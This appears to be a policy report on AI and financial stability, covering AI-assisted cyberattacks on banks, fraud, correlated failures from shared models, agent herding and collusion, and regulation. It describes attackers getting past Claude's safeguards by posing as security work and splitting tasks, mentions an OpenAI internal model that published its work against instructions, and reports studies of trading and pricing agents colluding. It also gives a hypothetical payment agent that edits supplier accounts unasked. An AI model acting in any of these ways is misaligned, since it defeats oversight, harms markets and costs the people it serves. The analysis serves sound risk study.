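The ESRB describes three hypothetical scenarios for how the damage could spread, without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals target smaller institutions. Several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, and authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. Customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies later downgrade the small banks, which makes their borrowing more expensive.

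In the espionage scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models for themselves. Within three months, their intelligence services have secret, lasting access to the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities. Payments continue normally, but foreign competitors receive confidential information and gradually take business from EU banks.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state uses a model to attack the systems that process payments and settle trades, combines the attack with a disinformation campaign, then leaks the model so that criminals can join in. The damage spreads because other institutions cannot easily replace these systems. The scenario also assumes that the defenders lack comparable models and that their backup arrangements can't cope with a simultaneous attack.

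### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in an espionage campaign that September. They tried to break into about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. According to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025), people chose the targets.

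Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the most important steps. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that the attackers relied heavily on publicly available tools and that there was no evidence they had developed custom malware. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting their requests as legitimate security work and dividing the operation into pieces that looked harmless.

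Anthropic is a good source on what Claude did, because the requests passed through its servers, but it has less direct evidence of who sent them. The company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, though independent agencies had not confirmed this at the time. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the claim "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders could not check its account with them.

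The share of work done by AI can be misleading, because a person who picks the target and decides what to steal may do a tenth of the work but determine most of the harm. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reported that Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, considered the episode exaggerated and described it as advanced automation. Even if he is right about the technology, the campaign may be no less dangerous, because automation lets a small group attack many organisations at once.

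### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole customer data. CrowdStrike described the campaign in a report published on 7 October. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX uses AI agents to turn an operator's instructions into tasks, and connects those agents to language models from other developers.

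CrowdStrike has strong evidence that the attacker used AI. It traced the attacks to a server that hosted ARTEX, then found ARTEX's settings and records of AI sessions on a second server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and xAI's Grok 4.6. Headlines that blamed Claude were therefore incomplete, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and Anthropic may never see the requests sent to them.

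The attacker's identity is less certain. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the person spoke Chinese and wanted money, partly because the prompts were in Chinese. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé and supplied personal details, which CrowdStrike thought were probably genuine. But a man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

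It is also unknown how many victims belong to this campaign. By 14 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The commission described them as "suspected" AI-agent attacks and was still investigating whether one group was behind them. Two weeks later the count had reached 20. Regulators had also detected more than 4.4 million attempts to scan financial systems for weaknesses, mostly from North Korean internet addresses. Officials warned that attackers can fake or reroute such addresses, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026).

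The largest disclosed leaks affected 43,246 customers at Yegaram Savings Bank, 38,490 at the brokerage Daishin Securities and 25,729 at Shinhan Bank, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. The spread across savings banks and crypto businesses resembles the ESRB's mildest scenario. But the attackers also reached some of the country's largest banks, and the firms disclosed losses of data, not money.

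Other attackers soon used the same tool. On 4 November CrowdStrike said Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations worldwide in 13 days. The group mainly used DeepSeek, which fits poorly with the ESRB's espionage scenario, which assumes that states would rely on models nobody else could get. GitHub, which hosted ARTEX, removed the original on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though they could not say how many belonged to criminals.

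### Whether AI made the difference

Even when investigators can prove that an attacker used AI, the attack might have succeeded without it. AI's contribution is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm the same attacker would have caused with the next best tools. Investigators can observe only the harm that occurred.

In South Korea, ordinary security weaknesses probably explain part of the damage. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing patches, poor oversight of unsupported systems and no round-the-clock monitoring. A skilled person could have exploited many of these gaps without AI. But the inspection does not show which gaps the attackers used, and a firm with weak security can still face more attacks because of AI.

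There is better evidence that AI increases the speed and number of attacks. The FBI reported in November that some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that AI had let Vapor Panda, already a sophisticated group, attack hundreds of organisations at once. He saw the main threat as faster and larger versions of existing attacks, which organisations can still detect if they monitor their systems well, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

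More attempts can do more damage even if each is less likely to succeed. Suppose a group can attack 20 banks by hand with a 10% success rate, or 200 banks with agents at 5%. On average, it would break into two banks by hand and ten with agents. Vapor Panda's campaign had 200 targets, but CrowdStrike confirmed only that some of the attacks worked, so that figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

Cost also determines who can attack on this scale. Researchers estimated that one Vapor Panda intrusion attempt used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At Claude Mythos Preview's listed price of $25 per million, those tokens would have cost $35,000. The group may have paid much less by running models on its own equipment.

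### Fraud

The evidence that fraudsters use AI is stronger than the evidence that AI has increased financial fraud. Data thefts like those in South Korea can make fraud easier, because a caller who knows a customer's name and bank sounds more convincing. The Financial Services Commission warned customers on 6 October about phishing and loan scams. By the end of the month, Daishin had found no sign that anyone had misused its customers' data.

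In 2026, CrowdStrike estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, 51% more than in the previous year, Cyber Daily reported. CrowdStrike also said that the hackers were using AI more and that one group, Stardust Chollima, had tripled the pace of its operations. But $1.46 billion of the total came from a single theft, in which a different group distributed tampered software through a compromised supplier.

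A 51% rise to $2.02 billion implies that about $1.34 billion was stolen the year before. Without the single large theft, the total would have fallen to about $0.56 billion. The figures therefore don't show that AI increased the amount stolen, although it may have helped some groups approach more victims.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies, and that North Koreans had used Claude to create false professional profiles and get jobs at large US companies (Semafor, *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt*, 2025). Neither case had a comparison group of similar criminals who did not use AI.

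Banks could improve the evidence by recording, for each confirmed fraud, whether AI generated the message, voice or identity document. Comparing losses from frauds with and without AI would still be difficult. If the most capable fraudsters adopt AI first, frauds that use it would cause larger losses on average even if AI did nothing to increase them.

### Biological misuse

Researchers in biology have compared how people perform with and without AI, a comparison that is missing for fraud. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work. The core task was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those who had the internet but no AI. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the difference is about four people versus five.

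The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish the task, but the numbers are too small to rule out a considerable effect. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(0.052 − 0.066) ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ −9 to +6 percentage points

The upper end would mean that AI almost doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%.

The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, some of which, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have reached their developer's lower threshold for help with known biological weapons. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who might gain more from a model because they can already do the physical work. On the other hand, completing a laboratory task is far from producing and using a weapon. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared, so the case for strict safeguards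 in biology depends mainly on the scale of the possible harm and on tests of the models' knowledge.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Banks have some advantages over attackers who use the same models. They can examine their own source code, they know which systems matter most, and they can repair a flaw permanently. Even so, *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that costs may favour attackers.

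In September 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of how firms were using frontier models to strengthen their security. Firms reported that the models found flaws faster than staff could respond. Experts rejected many of the findings as irrelevant or impossible to exploit, but the genuine ones put considerable pressure on repair teams. The review summarises firms' own accounts and contains no measurements, so it does not show how severe the bottleneck is.

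A companion article by the Bank of England, *Frontier AI: Harness engineering*, describes the harness a bank has to build around a model. The harness consists of the tools, workflows, controls and data that determine what the model can see, how staff check its findings and who receives them. Some firms use several specialised agents that check one another's findings before an engineer sees them. The Bank of England concluded that the benefits may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

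For example, a hypothetical repair team has 2,000 working hours a month, and needs one hour to check a possible flaw and ten to repair a real one. Only 30% of the possible flaws the model reports are real, but a good harness removes six of every seven false findings before staff see them.

| Possible flaws found each month | Harness | Hours spent checking | Real flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
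| 1,000 | No | 1,000 | 100 of 300 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 400 | 160 of 300 |
| 2,000 | No | 2,000 | 0 of 600 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 800 | 120 of 600 |

If the team checks every finding, it repairs fewer flaws when the model finds twice as many. A sensible team would check only the most serious findings, but that leaves others unexamined. Attackers face less of this problem because they can stop once they find a flaw they can exploit.

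The harness can also create risks. The model gives better results if it can read the bank's code and security plans, but anyone who compromises it could then learn where the bank is weak. Firms are therefore trying models in isolated copies of their systems, away from live payments. Smaller suppliers may lack the engineers to do this or to handle the reports their customers send them.

AI may help defenders more in detecting and investigating attacks. Daishin noticed suspicious access on 17 October and blocked the addresses involved, but then spent about ten days examining more than 60,000 signals disguised as normal traffic before it could confirm the leak. At two minutes each, checking them by hand would take 2,000 hours, and a model could do much of that work quickly. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury advised firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that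 could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. However, a system fast enough to stop an intruder can also shut down a legitimate service by mistake.

Banks also need to recover from attacks that their defences miss. UK supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a separate system that can take over if attackers compromise the main one, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Such a system is expensive to build and maintain. It could keep payments running after a destructive attack, but it would not have helped the customers in South Korea whose data attackers copied.

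## Shared models and agents in ordinary financial use

Financial firms can lose money through AI even when nobody attacks them. If a model misjudges a loan or an agent pays the wrong account, a single firm can usually absorb the loss. The financial system is in more danger when many firms make mistakes at the same time because they rely on the same models.

### What firms use AI for

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Generative AI, which creates text, code or images, made up 56% of the systems they reported. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, with about 31% of systems.

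Four in five firms had agents, mostly for office work and programming, but few let them act freely:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |
| Communicate with customers automatically | 16%, or 34% including plans for the next year |
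| Trade, start payments or approve customer outcomes | At most 9%, including plans |

These figures come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so 2% is about two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. AI use is also uneven. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly material.

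International evidence is older and thinner. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making little use of it for critical functions. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI makes firms' market decisions more alike.

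Caution about agents may not last. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said she expected agents to make payments on behalf of consumers and merchants, and to devise and carry out trading strategies.

### How many suppliers they rely on

UK firms depend more on outside suppliers than they did two years earlier, especially for their most important systems. The 2024 supplier shares below come from *BoE/FCA*, a summary of the previous survey by the law firm CMS.

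| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of highly material AI systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud suppliers' share of relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model suppliers' share of relationships | 44% | 54% |

The trend is approximate because different firms answered in 2026 and some questions changed. For example, the 2026 figure for models covers suppliers that provide them through an API.

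A share of relationships is also a poor measure of dependence. If the three largest model suppliers each have 18% of relationships and all the others are tiny, two relationships chosen at random involve the same supplier only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.18²). But that figure leaves out cases where different suppliers' software runs on the same developer's model. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms add to the undercount by classifying a bought model as their own after modifying it.

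### Outages, shared errors and similar decisions

In a correlated failure, many institutions go wrong together because they rely on the same thing. This can happen through an outage, a shared error or similar decisions, and each needs a different defence.

An outage is the easiest problem to notice because the supplier's service stops. A bank can then switch to another supplier, as it would if it lost access to a model for legal reasons. Many firms in the UK survey considered their cloud suppliers highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Switching is also harder when many banks do it at once, because a shared fallback supplier may not have enough capacity for all of them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns that computing capacity and specialist staff are also concentrated, which could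 limit firms' ability to respond to a disruption.

In a shared error, the service keeps running but gives many firms the same wrong answer. For example, a model might underestimate how many restaurants will fail in a recession, and the banks that use it would all lend too much to restaurants. A fallback doesn't help, because nothing appears to be broken, so no one switches to it. The banks might not discover the mistake until a recession comes.

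Similar decisions can do damage even if nobody makes an error. One fund may be right to sell a bond after bad news, but if hundreds sell within minutes, the price can collapse and force others to sell. Breeden warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered this risk in November, along with how agents at different institutions might interact.

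### Why adding firms barely helps

A financial system with many independent firms has some protection against error, because one firm's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Shared models weaken this protection. Imagine n banks that each estimate the losses on a similar set of loans. Each bank's error has a standard deviation of s, which measures its typical size, and any two banks' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one bank's error reveals nothing about another's, and if r is 1, all the banks make the same error. The variance of their average error, which is its standard deviation squared, is:

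s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of all n banks' errors. That variance consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing it by n² gives the variance of the average error.

| Number of firms | Standard deviation at r = 0 | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.44s | 0.74s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.33s | 0.71s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.32s | 0.71s |

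With 100 firms, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10s if their errors are independent and 0.71s if the correlation is 0.5. Adding another 900 firms cuts the first figure by more than two-thirds but leaves the second almost unchanged, because more firms reduce only the term (1 − r)/n, which reflects the part of each error peculiar to one firm. The shared part, r, doesn't cancel out. If s is £10 million, the combined error of 100 banks has a standard deviation of £100 million at r = 0 and about £711 million at r = 0.5.

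The table assumes firms of equal size. If ten firms held 62% of the market and another 90 held the rest, independent errors would cancel only about as well as among 25 equal firms, and the standard deviation at r = 0 would double to 0.20s. At r = 0.5 it would rise only from 0.71s to 0.72s, because most of it already comes from the error that firms share.

Firms can also reduce the combined error without diversifying their models. If each firm halves the amount it lets a model decide, s halves, and so does every figure in the table.

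### Nagaraj and Lee's argument

The fullest theoretical case that shared models threaten the financial system comes from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names. They start with a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. Their version for a single agent is:

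expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An agent's blast radius is how much its actions can affect. An agent might have a one in 10,000 chance, on each task, of taking a harmful action that destroys half the value of everything it can reach. The expected harm per task is then £50 if the agent can reach £1 million, and 50p if its reach is limited to £10,000.

Nagaraj and Lee then consider a large group of agents built on one model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. They conclude that because the agents share a model, adding more of them cannot reduce this loss below a certain level.

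For example, if each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of failing on any day, an average of one firm fails per day. If the failures are independent, about 4% of the firms fail on the worst 1% of days, and with 1,000 firms that share drops to about 2%. If the 100 firms instead share a model and all fail whenever it does, the average is still one failure per day, but every firm fails on the worst 1% of days. Every firm would still fail on those days if there were 1,000 or 10,000 of them.

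Agents can make this worse by responding to one another. If each agent's response depends on its own information and, with a weight w, on the average response of the others, an initial reaction grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w). A weight of 0.5 doubles the reaction, and a weight of 0.8 multiplies it by five. Nagaraj and Lee add that if agents defer to each other more under stress, they can all move together even without a shared shock. One agent can also persuade another to do something harmful, so separating their computer systems may not stop a problem from spreading.

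They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that the only effective remedy is to limit in advance how much firms depend on any one model. They also expect firms to spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others.

The claim about shared faults is sound because it follows from the same arithmetic as the variance formula. The claim about monitoring depends on stronger assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee assume that when harm is irreversible, a review comes too late to stop the action. This is realistic for an agent that trades in milliseconds, but less so for a payment to a supplier, which a bank can hold for an hour while someone checks it. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the model to real data the main unsolved problem, so they explain why a floor exists but don't show how high it is.

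Limiting dependence also has a drawback if some firms have to use a worse model. Suppose 100 firms all use the best model, and their errors each have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of their average error is then 0.90s. If spreading the firms over several models reduces the correlation to 0.3 but raises each firm's standard deviation by half, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.83s. The system becomes slightly safer but every firm does worse, so firms would not choose this arrangement themselves. If each firm's standard deviation rose by more than about 62%, the system would be worse off too.

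### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

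Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Banks are most likely to buy these models, so counting suppliers may make the financial system look more diverse than it is.

The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the r in the variance formula. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and a bank that uses one model to check another needs to know that too. If each model errs on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of cases and give the same wrong answer in a third of those. The checker then agrees with about 3% of the first model's mistakes. If each still errs on 10% of cases, but both err on 5% and give the same wrong answer in 60% of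 those, the checker agrees with 30% of the first model's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' leaderboard tests have fixed answers, whereas a bank makes lending decisions from its own records and may not know for years whether they were right. The résumé task is closer to a bank's work because it also involves choosing among people with incomplete information. The study supports the view that changing supplier doesn't guarantee independent judgement, but it can't show how closely two banks' losses would be correlated.

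### Experiments on herding

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. In a typical experiment, an asset is worth either £0 or £100, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The traders then act one at a time, and each can see what earlier traders did.

If the price stays fixed at £50, herding can be sensible. A trader who sees two people buy can infer that both probably had good hints. Even if the trader's own hint is bad, two good hints and one bad one imply a 70% chance that the asset is worth £100, so buying is the better choice. Every later trader can reason the same way. The first two hints are both wrong 9% of the time, and the whole group can then make the same mistake.

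In a real market, the price moves. After two purchases based on good hints, the chance that the asset is worth £100 is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, so the price should rise to about £84. A trader with a bad hint values the asset at £70 and so should sell. Copying the crowd under these conditions is a mistake, but people in laboratory experiments rarely do it. Cipriani and Guarino (2005), in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, and Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that people more often declined to trade or traded against the crowd.

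In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and herded less than people did. They could still herd when explicitly told to maximise profit in conditions where herding was profitable. Lee also co-wrote the theoretical paper on shared models, and so has published evidence on both sides of the question.

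The experiment is good evidence that language models do not naturally follow the crowd, but it gives each trader a separate hint. In a market, a hundred agents built on one model may read the same central bank statement and all reach the same view of it. They would then all sell together even though each followed its own judgement, as the models did in the laboratory. The majority of 100 traders with independent hints that are each right 70% of the time is almost never wrong, whereas 100 agents that share one reading with the same accuracy are all wrong 30% of the time.

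The Bank of England is studying herding by AI agents with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The study covers whether authorities should have circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market when faulty models cause a crash.

### Experiments on collusion

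Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, thought autonomous trading agents might collude by holding back from competing in order to earn more. Hall also thought they might threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell.

The best-known experiment concerns shop prices, not financial markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have produced. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually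 returned to high prices.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a simulated financial market. Trading programs with private information about an asset learned to use it less aggressively, which kept profits up and made prices less informative. In some conditions, the programs sustained this by punishing any rival that traded too aggressively. In others, bad luck early in training taught all of them to be overcautious. The second case is more a shared error than a strategy, and a regulator looking for threats or secret messages would find none.

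These programs learn by trial and error over a very large number of rounds, while a bank's language-model agent is already trained when it arrives. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language-model agents on setting product prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions considerably affected how far above it they went. A firm could therefore unintentionally change how hard its agent competes by rewriting a prompt.

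### From the laboratory to the market

The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but real firms differ in ways that the simulated traders don't. A pension fund that has to pay pensions for 40 years may buy a bond that a hedge fund has to sell. The two funds also give their models different data, instructions and limits. These differences make their decisions less correlated, even if both use the same model.

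Human approval matters because it slows decisions. If 100 funds each hold £1 billion of the same shares and a shared model recommends selling 10%, agents that can trade without approval would send £10 billion of sell orders within minutes. If only nine funds let agents do this, the immediate sales are £0.9 billion. Managers at the other 91 decide over hours or days, which gives buyers time to appear. Nine in 100 matches the highest share of UK firms that expect to use agents for trading, but the survey counts firms rather than the money they manage, so nine very large funds could sell much more.

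Requiring managers to approve a model's recommendations does less to make their decisions differ, because managers who all see prices falling and read the same recommendation may well all accept it. Shared loss limits can also make funds act alike, since funds that must all sell after a 10% loss will sell together whatever their models recommend. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures even when the models differ.

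Correlation also exists without AI. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money were following similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets, and that their selling had contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effect of AI is how much it increases or reduces this existing similarity. If the models herd less than people, as Hansen and Lee found, replacing some human traders with them could make a market calmer. No one has yet measured the net effect in a real market, and so few agents are trading that there is little to measure.

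According to Legal 500, Hall described agents as part of a "new age of delegation", but said people have always had trouble getting those who act for them to pursue the right goals. He did not call for new rules. An investment bank already limits what a new trader may buy, and it can put similar limits on an agent. The comparison is weaker for correlation, because human traders at different banks are not copies of one another.

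### How a model changes after approval

A system can become different from the one the bank tested when its model is updated, but also when its instructions, its tools or the other systems it deals with change.

| Change | Who makes it | Why the bank may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Supplier | The name and price may stay the same |
| New tool or wider permissions | Bank's own IT staff | The model itself has not changed |
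| New instructions | Team that uses the agent | A small edit may not seem to need approval |
| Contact with other agents | Customers and other firms | Nothing inside the bank has changed |

The consortium's members said that firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. They saw this dependence on suppliers as a possible source of correlated risk, since one update can change many firms' systems on the same day.

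Most firms put more effort into approving systems than into monitoring them. In the UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

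Before approving a model, banks have traditionally tried to understand how it turns inputs into outputs, which is feasible for a credit score with 20 variables. Several participants quoted in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) thought this would not remain workable for generative AI and agents. They favoured testing and monitoring the results of the whole system and limiting what it can do.

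### One payment agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to pay 1,000 supplier invoices a day. The agent matches each invoice to an order, compares the account number with the bank's list of suppliers, and pays amounts up to £10,000. About 40 invoices a day show an unfamiliar account number, and the agent refers them to staff. The bank tested the agent on 2,000 old invoices, including 20 with unfamiliar numbers, and approved it in March.

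In May, IT staff let the agent edit the supplier list so that it can correct addresses. In June, the developer updates the model, which becomes better at finishing tasks without help. When the new version meets an unfamiliar account number, it looks for confirmation in the email that came with the invoice, changes the list and pays. It handles 30 of the 40 cases this way each day. It gets 28 right, but in the other two it takes the account number of a delivery company mentioned in the same email. Each payment is £6,000, so the bank sends £12,000 a day to the wrong companies.

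It took both changes to cause the losses. The old model had permission to edit the list but never changed an account number, and the new model could not have changed one without that permission.

Some common checks would miss the problem or find it late. The developer could not vouch for the agent's behaviour at the bank, because it has never seen the bank's supplier list or the agent's permissions. A check of ten random payments each day would have about a 2% chance of including a wrong one, so finding one would take about 50 days on average, by which time the bank would have sent £600,000 to the wrong accounts. Rerunning the 2,000 old invoices could also miss the problem if the test system still had the permissions from March, because the agent would be unable to edit the supplier list and would correctly refer the invoice to staff.

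The same test with the agent's current permissions would almost certainly reveal the change, because 20 of the invoices have unfamiliar numbers and the new model handles three-quarters of such cases itself. But the bank has to know the model has changed, so it needs advance notice of updates or the right to stay on a fixed version until it finishes testing.

If the bank missed the update, it would still catch the problem on the first day by counting referrals. With an average of 40 a day, chance alone would usually move the number by about six in either direction, so a drop to ten is far outside the normal range. The drop gives staff a reason to check what the agent did with the 30 or so cases it would normally have referred, although it might only mean that a better agent needs less help.

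The surest protection is a rule in the payment system, outside the agent's control, that holds any payment to a recently changed account number until staff have confirmed the number with the supplier. This would stop the first wrong payment. It would work equally well if the cause were a new prompt, or another company's agent persuading the bank's agent to accept a new number. But staff would have to make about 40 calls a day, which would remove part of the saving the agent was supposed to bring.

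If 50 banks use the same model in the same way, the June update costs them a combined £600,000 a day, and all 50 may have to switch off their agents at once. They could reduce this risk by installing updates on different dates and sharing what they find. A bank that updates early would then discover the fault while the others still run the old version. But an update may contain a security fix, so a bank that waits several weeks to install ordinary updates needs to be able to install urgent fixes immediately.

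## Who can require what at each stage

A legal duty binds a company whether or not it agrees, and an authority or court can punish a breach. A supervisory expectation is a practice that a regulator wants to find when it examines a bank. The bank may do things differently if it can justify its choice, but the regulator has other powers if the result is unsafe. A voluntary commitment is a promise, and a company that breaks it usually harms only its reputation.

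Developers of frontier models have some legal duties and have made many voluntary commitments. Banks have older and stricter legal duties, and supervisors have added expectations about AI. Few rules connect the two sets of duties, so a supervisor that can close a bank may be unable to delay a model's release.

### Duties that begin before release

The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this notice can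 be due before training ends.

These duties also apply during training, but only for models that a developer supplies in the EU. A developer that intends to sell a model there must manage the model's risks from the start of the large pre-training run. A model that only its developer uses is generally outside the Act, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. The Act probably did not cover OpenAI's long-running model, which published its work against instructions, while only employees used it.

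The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the day of release, and can release the model without waiting for a response.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model no later than its release.

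SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The state can learn about a dangerous model before customers get it but has no power to approve or reject the release.

According to WXXI News, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration begins in November 2026. Large developers will have to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The office that oversees them is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

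| Stage | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice of a large model; risk management if the developer will supply it in the EU | Developer must follow its published framework | No direct control of the developer |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the Act if the model stays internal | Regular risk summaries to the state | No direct control of the developer |
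| Release | Risk report to the AI Office under the Code | Public report on the model | Bank must assess the model before relying on it |
| After release | Incident reports; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Incident reports | Bank must monitor its own use and report serious failures |

### What a breach costs

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

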